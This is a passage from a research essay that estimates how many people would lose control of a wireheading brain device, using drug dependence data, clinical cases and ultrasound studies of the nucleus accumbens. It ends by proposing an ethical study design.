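| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | – |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 37.5% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 50.4% (all stimulants) |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 34.1% |
| Opioids | – | – | 46.6% |
| Sedatives | – | – | 39.0% |

The wider definition probably explains much of the gap between the two countries. *Differentiation of Therapeutic and Illicit Drug Use via Metabolite Profiling* cites a third estimate, that 27% of American cannabis users develop a use disorder under newer criteria. A forecaster can make cannabis look harmless by quoting 8.9% or dangerous by quoting 34.1%.

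The 67.5% figure for nicotine leaves out people who tried tobacco a few times and stopped, because the American survey put its detailed tobacco questions only to people who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes or used a similar amount of other tobacco. The figure therefore doesn't show that most people who try a legal, quick and cheap reward get hooked. Using an earlier survey, James Anthony and colleagues estimated in 1994 that about 32% of people who had ever used tobacco became dependent, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol.

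Tobacco still comes first in that survey, although cocaine and heroin give far more intense pleasure, which is a reason not to judge a device by how good one press feels. A cigarette acts within seconds and leaves the smoker able to work, so someone can smoke twenty a day without rearranging their life. A safe implant might have the same advantages. People can also be dependent in this way without giving up most other activities. Most daily smokers hold jobs and bring up children. SAMHSA's *Key Substance Use and Mental Health Indicators in the United States* (2025) reports that 59% of current smokers smoked every day in 2024. Only 10.8% of current drinkers drank heavily, meaning they had at least four or five drinks on one occasion on five or more days in a month.

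The timing of dependence varies as much as the rates. In the study by Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, half of the cocaine cases appeared within about four years of first use, while half of the nicotine cases took about 27 years to appear. A two-year trial of cigarettes would therefore have made them look fairly safe. The same group estimated that 84% of people dependent on nicotine eventually stop meeting the criteria for dependence, compared with 91% for alcohol, 97% for cannabis and 99% for cocaine. These lifetime figures are projections, and recovery can take decades, but they are evidence against the idea that people who lose control never regain it.

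Age matters too. Drug Policy Facts' *Development of Substance Use Disorders By Adolescents Estimated Using NSDUH Data* reports that among cannabis users who had first tried the drug more than three years earlier, 20.1% of adolescents and 10.9% of young adults had a disorder. A forecast for healthy adults would therefore be too low for a device that teenagers could get.

### Would a device do better or worse than drugs?

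Some features of drug use make these rates too high to use as estimates for an implant. People who try illegal drugs are more willing than average to take risks, and some are desperate. Cougle (2021) lists lower income among the predictors of moving from first use to dependence. Electrical stimulation might also avoid the withdrawal that many drugs cause, which gives users a reason to continue unrelated to pleasure, and the toxic effects that add to the harms doctors count in a diagnosis.

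Tolerance, cost and the risk of arrest make the rates too low because they discourage use. *Facilitators of and barriers to healthcare providers’ adoption of harm reduction* suggests that the low figure for cannabis may partly reflect infrequent use, weak products, limited availability, legal status and social disapproval.

Many people also dislike their first dose. According to Smith and Grisel, people whose first experience of a drug is more rewarding and less unpleasant are more likely to continue and to develop a disorder. Some people carry gene variants that make them flush and feel nauseated after a small amount of alcohol, which protects them from developing a disorder. An implant designed to feel good from the first press would remove this kind of protection. But inherited traits might cause both the pleasant first experience and the later disorder, so making everyone's first press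 pleasant might raise the rate of disorder by less than the correlation suggests.

The net effect of these biases is hard to estimate, but figures for whole populations limit how harmful a comparable device could be. DB Recovery Resources' *2025 National Survey on Drug Use* (2026) reports that 15.3% of Americans aged 12 or older had a disorder involving alcohol or other drugs in 2025. That figure comes after generations of legal alcohol and includes mild cases, but it excludes nicotine. For most people to lose control of a device, the share affected would have to be more than three times as high. That is possible for something that feels better and costs nothing, but a forecaster who expects it has to explain why so many more people would lose control.

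### The soldiers who came home from Vietnam

In 1971, the US government feared that thousands of soldiers would return from Vietnam addicted to heroin. It commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what became of them. Her team interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had left Vietnam that September, choosing some at random and others because they had tested positive for drugs on departure.

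Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and pure enough to smoke. In the random sample, nearly half of the men had tried heroin or opium there, and about a fifth said they had become addicted. Only about 5% of the addicted men became addicted again in their first year home, and about 12% within three years. Abstinence doesn't fully explain this, because about half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam took an opiate again after returning, and most of those who did were not addicted again.

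Writers who think addiction depends on circumstances often cite these results. They argue that the men used heroin to cope with fear and boredom and gave it up when they no longer needed to. Critics reply that too much else changed when the men came home. Heroin in American cities was weaker and far more expensive, and users usually had to inject it to feel much. The men had left behind the places and people they associated with the drug. The army also tested their urine before departure and held back anyone who failed, which gave every user a strong reason to quit. Many had started only because heroin was so easy to get, so they may have been less prone to addiction than people who sought it out at home.

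In a 1993 lecture, Robins asked whether the veterans' recovery was a fluke. She argued that it surprised experts so much partly because they were comparing the men with addicts in treatment, who are the least likely to recover. This is a good reply to the claim that the veterans were exceptional, but it doesn't settle which of the changes led to their recovery. That would have required following men who went home and could still buy pure heroin for a few dollars.

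That missing group matters most for wireheading, because someone with an implant would still have it, at the same strength and price, after moving house. The low relapse rate is therefore poor evidence that people could give up a device by changing their lives.

The figures from Vietnam itself transfer better, because they show what happened when a powerful drug was cheap and easy to get. Even so, just over half of the men never tried an opiate there. A fifth of the men became addicted, which is somewhat over 40% of those who tried one. War probably made this rate higher than it would be for people living comfortably at home, while the prospect of punishment and of a urine test at the airport may have made it lower.

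### Cocaine or five dollars

The lever experiments raised the question of what users do when they have an alternative, and researchers have tested this in people too. In 2000, Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and his colleagues published an experiment with experienced crack smokers who lived on a hospital ward. Each session began with a sample dose of smoked cocaine, which varied between sessions up to 50 milligrams. Volunteers then had five chances to choose between the same dose and either $5 in cash or a $5 shopping voucher. They collected the money or vouchers when they left the hospital.

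The volunteers mostly chose cocaine when the dose was high and turned it down more often when the dose was low. They gave up the drug more readily for cash than for vouchers. John Tierney reported in *The New York Times* in 2013 that when Hart raised the alternative to $20, in studies of both crack and methamphetamine users, every user took the money.

This is strong evidence against the belief that one dose makes an addicted person unable to refuse the next. These people smoked crack regularly, had just had some, and still weighed another dose against the cash or voucher on offer. But refusing a dose in the experiment didn't mean giving up cocaine, because a volunteer who took the cash could spend it on crack a few weeks later. That may be one reason cash worked better than vouchers.

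The volunteers also differ from users at home. Researchers don't give cocaine to people who are trying to quit, so the sample left out those most troubled by their use. It also left out people with weak hearts and people whose lives were too chaotic for weeks of hospital rules. On the ward, a nurse controlled the supply, no dealer called, and someone offered an alternative every time, whereas users at home have to arrange one themselves.

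Contingency management, in which clinics pay people for each drug test they pass, tests the same idea outside the ward. *Emerging neuromodulation treatments for opioid and stimulant use disorders* (Howard, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which this was the only kind of treatment that increased the odds of a cocaine-free test, roughly doubling them. But in one of the largest trials, fewer than 20% of participants achieved abstinence. Money can reduce cocaine use outside the hospital, but much less than the $20 result suggests.

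Hart's cocaine was pure, free and legal to smoke on the ward, which removes some of the usual reasons why drugs understate the pull of a device. The volunteers' poverty makes the result harder to apply to other people. Most came from low-income neighbourhoods, according to Tierney, and $20 would tempt a well-paid engineer much less. The engineer might also prefer to spend the time on something other than smoking crack, but pressing a button takes very little time, and giving up one press would hardly seem worth $20 to either the engineer or the volunteers.

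### Raised wanting in people who did not ask for it

People with Parkinson's disease take dopamine drugs to treat their movement problems, unlike everyone in the studies so far, who chose to take a drug for its effect on their mind. The disease kills dopamine neurons that control movement. Doctors replace the lost signal with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. These drugs also reach the reward circuitry, where the disease has usually done less damage.

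Some patients then develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) gives estimates of 15%, 28% and 40% from different studies, and a range of 2.2% to 7% for gambling disorder alone. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* (Ulisse, Albitar and colleagues, 2025) puts gambling disorder in the general American population at 0.2% to 0.3%. The rate in patients looks at least seven times as high, although the Parkinson's studies often rely on questionnaires that may also count milder problems.

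To see what the drugs contribute, researchers have to compare patients who take them with patients who don't. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found at least one of these disorders in 17.1% of those on a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed patients over time and reported in 2018 that 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who had never taken one.

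Doctors did not assign these drugs at random. They tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to the disorders anyway, so the drugs' true effect is probably smaller than the difference between the groups. But the disease alone does not seem to be enough to cause the disorders. Weintraub's group reported in 2013 that newly diagnosed, untreated patients had these symptoms about as often as healthy people.

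Much of the increased wanting was for things other than the medicine. Patients placed bets or bought shoes, and some with no history of drug problems began using crack compulsively. Some developed punding, the repetition of a pointless activity for hours, such as sorting objects or taking them apart and reassembling them. According to Scanferla and Djamshidian, patients often find punding unrewarding, yet become anxious or annoyed when someone interrupts them. One man whose doctors were increasing his dose of an agonist felt an uncontrollable urge to kill cats he had adopted, which distressed and confused him.

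A smaller group overuses the medicine itself. In dopamine dysregulation syndrome, patients take more than they need to control their movements, press their doctors for higher doses, and hoard pills or get extra ones elsewhere. They continue even when the drug makes them writhe involuntarily. Estimates of how many patients have the syndrome range from 2.2% to 10.4%. In brain scans, levodopa released more dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, in these patients than in others with Parkinson's disease.

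These patients are the closest large group to people with a wireheading device, since they have a supply of a drug that raises dopamine and can decide how much to take. But a pill takes half an hour or so to work, which makes it a much weaker reinforcer than a button, and a doctor has to prescribe it. For both reasons, 2% to 10% is more likely to be too low than too high for a device that acts on dopamine. The figure could still be too high for healthy people, because a patient may be unable to stand up when a dose wears off, so some of the escalation may be an attempt to keep moving.

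These patients' accounts of their own condition are also unreliable. Many don't regard their behaviour as a problem, others hide it out of shame, and their spouses often give a different account. A study of wireheading that relied on users to report loss of control could therefore miss much of it, so it should also interview someone who lives with each user.

### Pressing a button for pain relief

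Hospitals routinely give patients recovering from an operation a push-button pump that delivers small doses of an opioid, typically a milligram of morphine. After each dose, a lock-out blocks further doses for five or ten minutes. If opioids on demand were always irresistible, nurses would see patients pressing the button constantly and begging to keep the pump.

A 2015 Cochrane review by Ewan McNicol and colleagues combined 49 trials that compared these pumps with opioids that staff gave by injection or other means. Patients with a button had somewhat less pain and used slightly more morphine, about 7 milligrams extra in the first day. Many stop pressing before the pain has completely gone, partly because more morphine makes them sick or drowsy. Most never ask for the pump again after returning it.

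Patients' use of pain pumps is weak evidence about wireheading. Their main reason for pressing the button fades with the pain, most have the pump for only a few days, and the lock-out would hide any compulsive use. Researchers could get better evidence from existing hospital records, because the pump also logs the presses it ignores. If patients kept pressing during the lock-out after their pain had eased, that would suggest they wanted the drug for something other than pain relief.

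Opioid use after discharge is less reassuring. Chad Brummett and colleagues studied 36,177 American adults who had not been taking opioids before an operation and found in 2017 that about 6% were still filling opioid prescriptions three to six months later, compared with 0.4% of a group that had no surgery. The rate was almost the same after minor operations as after major ones, so the size of the wound probably doesn't explain it. Some of these patients will have had lasting pain, and the study didn't measure addiction or look specifically at pumps. But the study is a better guide than patients' behavior on the ward, because these patients could take the pills home.

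Morphine causes nausea and sleepiness, which limit how much people use and make it easier to stop. A well-aimed current from an electrode might not have these side effects. But the patients were in pain, which gave them a reason to press that healthy people don't have.

### Intense pleasure through meditation

Some meditators report that they can produce intense joy at will by entering states of deep concentration that Buddhists call jhanas. In 2013, Michael Hagerty and colleagues tested one such claim by scanning the brain of one highly trained meditator. Activity in his nucleus accumbens rose when he entered a jhana. The researchers considered three external ways he might have stimulated his reward system, rejected all three, and concluded that he did it by thought alone.

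If that is right, he has had something like a free, legal, unlimited wireheading device for years and has not starved. Other practitioners describe similar restraint. For example, Scott Alexander's 2022 post *Nick Cammarata On Jhana* collects reports from a meditator who found the states far more pleasurable than sex but did not come to crave them.

The brain evidence is weak. The accumbens is active during wanting as well as liking, so the scan can't confirm that the man felt joy. In 2024, Winson Yang, Matthew Sacchet and colleagues published a study that used a stronger scanner and many sessions, but it too had only one participant. Paul Dennison studied 29 practitioners in 2019 with electrodes on the scalp, which can't readily pick up activity as deep as the accumbens. None of this research was designed to measure how often meditators use the states at home, or whether anyone neglects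 their family to do so.

Even with good scans, meditators would be a poor model for the public, because ordinary buyers of an effortless device would probably show less restraint. Reaching a jhana usually takes long training, which impatient people give up, and each session requires effort and quiet, unlike pressing a button. Buddhist teachers also warn students against becoming attached to the pleasure. Some speak of "jhana junkies", so at least a few people seem to overdo it.

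The reports are more useful for forecasting how people would use an implant that raised only liking. If these people do feel great pleasure without craving, they fit the prediction that such an implant would see moderate use, and this evidence could justify a small change in the forecast. It should hardly change a forecast about an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle.

### Paying to want less

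Some people with access to a reward spend money and accept risks to make it less tempting. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, so a person who takes it feels little or no effect from heroin. It also weakens the effect of alcohol, because the pleasure of drinking depends partly on the brain's own opioids. A 2023 review in *JAMA* by Melissa McPheeters and colleagues estimated that treating 11 people with an alcohol use disorder with oral naltrexone prevents one of them from returning to heavy drinking.

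In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Someone who takes naltrexone because he expects to want heroin later in the week fits this description well. He may end up wanting the drug as much as he expected, and as much as anyone else does, but he doesn't endorse that desire and acted against it while he could. Someone could likewise keep using a device heavily without approving of their own use.

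People who want to be rid of a craving, like Frankfurt's addict, don't always succeed. Howard and colleagues report that people with opioid addiction stick to naltrexone, which blocks opioids, less well than to methadone or buprenorphine, which satisfy some of the craving. Naltrexone also requires a period without opioids first, and does not seem to reduce opioid craving directly. A monthly injection replaces thirty daily decisions with one, but people still have to get through withdrawal to receive it. In an American trial of people who had volunteered for treatment, published by Joshua Lee and colleagues in 2018, 28% of those assigned to the injection never started it, compared with 6% of those assigned to buprenorphine.

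Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, seems to reduce wanting itself. In a 2025 study by Christian Hendershot and colleagues, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide drank less when researchers offered them alcohol in a laboratory. In daily life they reported less craving and fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

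This trial shows that a drug can reduce craving in people with a drinking disorder. It doesn't show whether they would choose to reduce it, because the participants were not seeking treatment for their drinking. Better evidence about that choice comes from the millions of people who take drugs of this class to lose weight. The drugs work largely by reducing appetite, so these people are choosing to want food less, many at their own expense.

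A few people have even had brain surgery to treat their addiction. Howard and colleagues list seven reports of deep brain stimulation for opioid or stimulant addiction, covering 12 patients in total. The electrodes were in or around the nucleus accumbens, where a wireheading company might also put them. In the largest report, two of four patients stopped using drugs and one used them less. Surgeons removed the fourth patient's device because the patient did not comply with the study's requirements. In a newer method, doctors aim ultrasound at the accumbens from outside the head. Of eight people who had one session, five were abstinent 90 days later and the other three were using drugs less.

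These small studies are weak evidence that the treatment works, because none had a separate untreated group and researchers are more likely to report successes. They are stronger evidence about endorsement, because a patient who agrees to brain surgery to stop wanting heroin sincerely wants to lose that desire, whether or not the operation succeeds.

People who seek treatment are far from typical drug users, though. The US national drug survey has repeatedly found that most people with a substance use disorder who get no treatment don't think they need any. Those who do seek it may also be under pressure from a judge, an employer or a spouse. And much of what they regret is damage that an implant might not do, such as overdoses, debts and hangovers. Evidence from drug users therefore probably overstates how many owners of a cheap, harmless device would disapprove of their own use. Owners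 might still regret the evenings they spent on it, but that is easier to live with than liver failure.

In the surgical cases, continuous current in the accumbens may work by disrupting the circuit, much as a temporary injury would, and it reduced one patient's ratings of craving. If a device could reduce wanting as well as increase it, its owner would have an option that rats pressing a lever did not. Some owners might use it to stop smoking or eat less.

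## Combine the evidence and design the missing study

A forecast of loss of control requires an estimate for each step from being offered a device to losing control of its use, and no single kind of evidence provides them all. Surveys are most useful for estimating uptake, and data on drug use for estimating loss of control. None of the sources provides much evidence on continued use.

### A dial for a healthy adult, a button for a depressed one

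Suppose a hospital offers a healthy adult a free, removable implant with a dial. The dial raises both wanting and liking, has a fixed maximum strength and works for at most an hour a day. The hospital also offers a severely depressed adult an implant with a similar effect, but this one has a button and no limit. Both forecasts cover the two years after a single offer, and continued use means that the person is still using the device in most weeks at the end of that period.

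Drug surveys report what share of people who *tried* a drug became dependent, but the formula requires the share among those who *continued*. If 8.9% of people who try cannabis become dependent and 60% continue using it, about 15% of those who continue become dependent (8.9 ÷ 0.60). The tables convert drug rates this way, using the middle value for continued use.

These are the values for the healthy adult with the dial:

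| Input | Low | Middle | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 5% | 20% | 50% | Low: judgement that surgery deters most people. Middle: judgement, starting from the 16% who accepted Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey. High: the 53% who accepted a pill in Hindriks and Douven's survey, rounded down |
| Continued use | 30% | 60% | 90% | Low: judgement that many people get bored. Middle: the 59% of De Brigard's students who would stay in a machine, knowing only that life outside was different. High: the roughly 90% of students who kept a mug or chocolate bar they had received at random |
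| Loss of control | 2% | 10% | 35% | Low: the lowest estimate for Parkinson's patients who overuse their medicine. Middle: American cannabis dependence, converted to 15%, then lowered by judgement because of the cap and the two-year limit. High: American cocaine dependence, converted |

And these are the values for the severely depressed adult with the button:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Source |
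|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 20% | 50% | 80% | Middle: judgement that hope of relief would offset fear of surgery, which leaves uptake near the 53% for the pill. High: judgement, starting from the 87% of De Brigard's students who preferred the machine to prison |
| Continued use | 60% | 80% | 95% | Middle and high: judgement. B-19 protested when staff took his button away and Synofzik's patient asked for more current, but two patients can't supply a rate |
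| Loss of control | 10% | 40% | 80% | Middle: judgement, between the converted rates for cocaine (26%) and for soldiers who tried opiates in Vietnam (about 50%). High: judgement, raised from the 60% of mice that kept pressing despite shocks |

The low values in the second table are the healthy adult's middle values, to cover the possibility that neither depression nor the missing cap makes any difference. Even numbers taken directly from a source depend on a judgement that the source resembles the device.

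Multiplying the three inputs gives the share of people offered the device who would lose control. Each of the last three rows changes one input from its low to its high value and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Calculation | Healthy adult, dial | Depressed adult, button |
|---|---|---|
| All low | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| All middle | 1.2% | 16% |
| All high | 16% | 61% |
| Change uptake only | 0.3% to 3% | 6% to 26% |
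| Change continued use only | 0.6% to 1.8% | 12% to 19% |
| Change loss of control only | 0.2% to 4.2% | 4% to 32% |

In both cases, the forecast depends most on how often people lose control, so better evidence about that would improve it more than another survey of uptake. The middle estimates are that 6% of healthy adults who try the dial lose control of it, as do 32% of depressed adults who try the button. Because the two cases differ in both the person and the device, comparing them can't show how much of the added risk comes from depression and how much from the button's lack of a cap.

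The all-low and all-high rows exaggerate the uncertainty, because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined 80% range is roughly 0.1% to 5% for the healthy adult and 2% to 30% for the depressed one. But the errors are probably not independent, because a device more pleasurable than the forecaster imagined would raise uptake, continued use and perhaps loss of control together. The combined range should therefore be wider than these figures but narrower than the range from the all-low row to the all-high row.

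### Adjust for poor transfer and shared origins

When a source transfers poorly, the forecaster can take a weighted average of its figure and the one they would have used without it. For example, they might see a one-in-five chance that depressed people with a button would behave like the mice, and otherwise expect 35% to lose control. The weighted average is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 35%, or 40%, the middle value in the table. Using the mouse figure of 60% directly would have raised the overall forecast from 16% to 24%.

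Forecasters should adjust each estimate for known differences before combining it with others. If the survey was about a pill and the device needs surgery, for example, they should lower the survey's uptake figure. They should also widen the range when the evidence transfers poorly, and sometimes that is the only adjustment they can defend.

Sources that share an origin should count once, like the essay and the novel in which the novelist made the same guess. Three articles about B-19 describe the same man and draw mostly on Heath's own papers, so a forecaster should apply one likelihood ratio to all three together.

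Inputs can also share a source, and its bias can then compound when they are multiplied. The middle values for the healthy adult's uptake and continued use both start from students' answers about an imagined machine. If students are 25% more willing than the public to accept such a device and 25% more willing to keep it, the product of the two values is 56% too high (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56).

### Faults to look for in someone else's prediction

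Most bad predictions about wireheading go wrong in a few recognisable ways:

- The prediction depends on one vivid case. Turchin and Denkenberger use Portenoy's patient in this way, and Taylor relies almost as heavily on a single remark by Heath.
- It has no denominator. "Some patients pressed all day" leaves out how many patients had a button. The reassuring claim about thousands of patients with deep brain stimulation has the wrong denominator, because almost none of them had a button.
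- It treats craving as pleasure. Someone counts B-19's presses and concludes that he was in bliss.
- It treats a refusal before use as a forecast of behaviour after it. "I would never touch it" is about uptake only.
- It has no date or threshold, so its author can claim success whatever happens.

A prediction with all of these faults could still come true, but the faults are a reason to ignore its author's confidence and start again from the underlying evidence.

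### Reaching the nucleus accumbens without surgery

Researchers can't ethically implant electrodes in healthy people to see what they do with a button that controls them, but ultrasound might allow part of the experiment. In transcranial ultrasound stimulation, a transducer placed against the head focuses sound waves on a spot a few millimetres across. According to *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder* (Komarnyckyj, Sherpa and colleagues, 2026), the waves seem to act mechanically, by briefly displacing the membranes of neurons and opening channels that respond to pressure.

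In *Non-invasive suppression of the human nucleus accumbens (NAc) with transcranial focused ultrasound*, Peng, Connolly and colleagues (2024) tried this on ten healthy adults in a pilot study with brain scans. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative experiment, in which they stimulated 26 healthy adults aged 20 to 65 and tested how they learned from rewards.

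Each person had three stimulation sessions at least a week apart, in varying order. One session delivered 80 seconds of pulsed ultrasound to the left nucleus accumbens, and another delivered it to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which also helps guide choices. The third was a sham, with the transducer off and headphones playing a sound like that of the pulses.

Afterwards, participants played a game for about an hour, mostly in a brain scanner. They saw two of three symbols and picked the one they thought more likely to pay. One symbol paid 70% of the time and the others 30%, and the best symbol changed every 25 trials. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £10.

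After ultrasound to the accumbens, a win made people more likely to repeat their choice than it did after the sham (d = 0.53) or after ultrasound to the other region (d = 0.69). The researchers also fitted a standard learning model to the choices. It assumes that people estimate how well each symbol pays and revise the estimate after every outcome:

> new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

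The outcome is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. In an invented example, a win would move someone's estimate from 0.50 to 0.65 if α were 0.3, and to 0.70 if α were 0.4. Ultrasound to the accumbens raised α after wins but left it unchanged after misses.

This didn't always help. When a poor symbol happened to produce a reward, people became more likely to choose it again even when the best symbol was available. They did choose the best symbol more often late in each run of 25 trials, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers looked for it only in the parts of the session where they had already found the clearest effect. The experimenters also knew which treatment they were giving.

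Three women with electrodes implanted in the accumbens to treat anorexia played a similar game with the current on and off. They were less responsive to wins with it on, the opposite of the ultrasound result. Yaakub and colleagues think the most likely reason is that their ultrasound excites the region while high-frequency current has something like an inhibitory effect. A forecast that specifies only "stimulation of the nucleus accumbens" therefore leaves open whether people would become more or less responsive to wins.

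The study did not measure pleasure or a wish for more. Participants filled in a questionnaire about side effects and, when asked at the end, reported no noticeable difference between the sessions, so they can hardly have felt anything like B-19's euphoria. But wanting can change without a noticeable feeling, as it did in the cocaine users who kept pressing for a dose they couldn't detect. The participants also had no control over the ultrasound, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would work to get it.

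### Newer results and their limits

A trial at Uppsala University in Sweden nearly repeats the experiment. According to the public trial registry ISRCTN (2026), researchers plan to stimulate both sides of the accumbens in 29 healthy adults and to finish in February 2027. Each person also gets a sham treatment and real ultrasound aimed at fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The listed outcomes are reward learning, brain waves and pupil size. Participants also guess which treatment they had and rate how sure they are, but the outcomes again don't include pleasure or a wish for more.

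Changing brain activity does not necessarily change how an experience feels. *Multi-focal ultrasound neuromodulation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (Clarke, Mugglestone and colleagues, 2026) reports a double-blind study of 32 healthy adults in which ultrasound disrupted pain processing but had no significant overall effect on pain intensity. Effects on mood may also be brief. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 19 people with depression who had ultrasound aimed at a different region. They had improved more than a sham group after 24 hours, but not after seven days.

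The most dramatic results come from people with addictions. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* reports that ultrasound to the accumbens cut craving in response to drug cues by about 90% in people with severe opioid addiction. It describes the method as low-intensity and its safety record as favourable. Komarnyckyj and colleagues dispute that the intensity was low. They write that the same research group used equivalent intensities in a trial where a participant suffered brain injury, including tiny haemorrhages, and that the exposure in that trial was well above the recommended limit. The craving trials had no separate sham groups, so they are a poor guide to what a safe dose would do in healthy volunteers. They also suggest that the ultrasound reduces wanting, whereas a wireheading company might aim to increase it.

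### What companies say they will sell

Nudge, an American company, is developing an ultrasound helmet. In *Our Mission, Technology, and Approach* (2025), Nudge says it will start with medical conditions such as addiction, chronic pain and anxiety. It eventually expects everyone to use the technology, for purposes that include improving mood, and wants a home version "as ubiquitous as headphones are today". Nudge's *Building Whole Brain Interfaces for Everyday Life* (2025) announces $100 million in funding and plans for a consumer-grade product.

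The existing helmet works inside an MRI scanner, and Nudge's *Studies* describes the current projects as research, not treatment. Nudge's plans mention better mood but not a button that gives pleasure on demand. The plans also aren't independent evidence that ultrasound can change how people respond to reward, because Nudge's *About Our Studies* (2025) cites an early version of the paper by Yaakub and colleagues.

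Other companies want to keep a clinician involved. Knutsson reports in *China's ultrasound brain tech race heats up* that Gestala, in China, plans a wearable helmet for supervised home use, first for pain and later for depression. Grey Matter Neurosciences, in Toronto, expects to start a depression trial in early 2027 and eventually offer supervised treatment at home, according to Curing with Sound's *Focused Ultrasound for Depression and Beyond with Grey Matter Neurosciences*.

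People can already buy headsets for mood, but these use a weak current between electrodes on the head instead of ultrasound, and they mainly affect the surface of the brain. *Fejre húzzuk, jobb kedvünk lesz?* (Magyar Nemzet, 2026), a Hungarian newspaper article, describes a $495 headset from the company Mave Health that is meant to improve mood and concentration with 20 minutes' use a day. Mave sells it as a lifestyle product, so it needs no approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. If an ultrasound company could take the same route, its device might reach the public before anyone had measured wanting or loss of control.

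### The study that is missing

The first obstacle is timing. In the 2025 experiment, the effect on choices was clearest about half an hour after the ultrasound, and a button that worked half an hour late would be a weak reinforcer. Faster effects may be possible, since Nudge cites a trial in which ultrasound relieved chronic pain within seconds. Researchers should begin with a pilot to find a setting within the safety limits that people notice soon after it starts. If they can't find one, they could still test whether people want the stimulation without feeling anything from it, but they would be studying something much weaker than the device in either forecast.

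With a suitable setting, the main study could run like this:

1. Before the first session, each participant predicts their own ratings and choices. The researchers publish their predictions too, along with the analysis they plan to run.

2. Participants receive ultrasound to the accumbens, ultrasound to the fluid-filled spaces and a sham, on different days and in random order. For the sham, a gel pad can block the ultrasound while preserving its sound and touch, as in *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers*. Staff should know the pads only by letters, a method that *Investigating low intensity focused ultrasound pulsation in anhedonic depression* (2025) describes for a trial in Los Angeles. Everyone then guesses which treatment they had.

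3. Participants rate liking and wanting separately. "How pleasant do you feel right now?" covers liking, and "How much do you want another burst?" covers wanting. The Los Angeles trial asks a similar pair of questions about daily life: whether people look forward to an activity, and how much they enjoy the one they are doing.

4. They make real choices between another short burst and either cash, from £1 to £20, or 15 minutes with a friend they have brought along. A computer picks one choice at random and the staff carry it out, so every answer might count. The burst, the cash and the friend should all be available at once, or impatience could decide the result. Participants choose again the next day, when any priming effect should have faded.

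5. Before each round, they can lock themselves out of further bursts for the rest of the day. Sometimes this is free and sometimes it costs £2. A person who pays to be locked out while rating their wanting at 90 out of 100 has a desire they don't endorse.

6. Researchers follow everyone for a year. They ask whether the participant still wants the stimulation and approves of having had it, and they interview someone who lives with them. They also ask about food, alcohol, gambling and spending, because stimulation near the accumbens may change desires for other things, as *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a 2026 review of brain surgery for addiction, warns.

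The ratings and choices are more useful together. If people gave up £10 for a burst they rated no more pleasant than the sham, that would be strong evidence of wanting without liking in healthy people. If they rated it as very pleasant but took £1 instead, that would be the first direct evidence for the optimists' view. The larger the gap between predicted and actual choices, the less we should trust the survey answers behind the forecast.

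### What different sample sizes can show

If a study of *n* people finds no cases of an outcome, the highest true rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large samples, *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| People studied, with no cases | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 26 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The middle forecast is that 6% of healthy people who try the dial lose control of it. If that is right, a study of 26 people would have about a one in five chance of finding no cases (0.94²⁶ ≈ 0.20), and a study of 100 would have about a 0.2% chance. To get the upper limit on the rate below 1%, researchers would need about 300 people and no cases. If one of the 300 did lose control, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, and they would need about 475 people in total to bring it back under 1%.

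The calculation covers only outcomes that could have happened and that somebody looked for. The 26 people in the 2025 experiment had nothing to use, so the absence of compulsive users among them doesn't show that the rate is below 11%. The limit also applies only to the period studied. Half of the American cocaine cases took more than about four years to appear, so finding no cases among 300 people after a year would be reassuring about the first year but much less so about the fifth.

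Detecting an average change in ratings takes far fewer people than detecting a rare outcome. If each participant receives both the real treatment and the sham, about 34 people are enough to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5) 80% of the time, and about 90 are enough for a smaller one (d = 0.3). A sensible plan would test wanting and liking in about 100 people first, and enrol hundreds more only if wanting rose.

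### What an ethical study cannot test

Ultrasound is safe enough for such a study only within limits. The main limit is on the mechanical index, which measures the risk that sound waves will form and collapse bubbles in tissue. An international group of specialists recommends keeping it at or below 1.9 and also limits heating. Komarnyckyj and colleagues report no serious harm within those limits, but say it is unknown whether repeated stimulation of the accumbens would improve, preserve or disrupt the circuit. This uncertainty is a reason to allow each participant only a few sessions, but the study then could not follow a habit as it formed.

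Consent is harder than usual because the treatment might create the desire for more. Researchers should ask for it again several days after each session, pay people in full if they withdraw, and give a doctor outside the team the power to stop anyone's participation. For the same reason, they should set a low fixed maximum for the choices people make during a session.

Screening protects participants but biases the result. The Uppsala trial excludes people with a history of addiction, depression or serious mental illness, and a study of wanting should probably exclude them too. The study's upper limit would then apply only to the people least likely to lose control.

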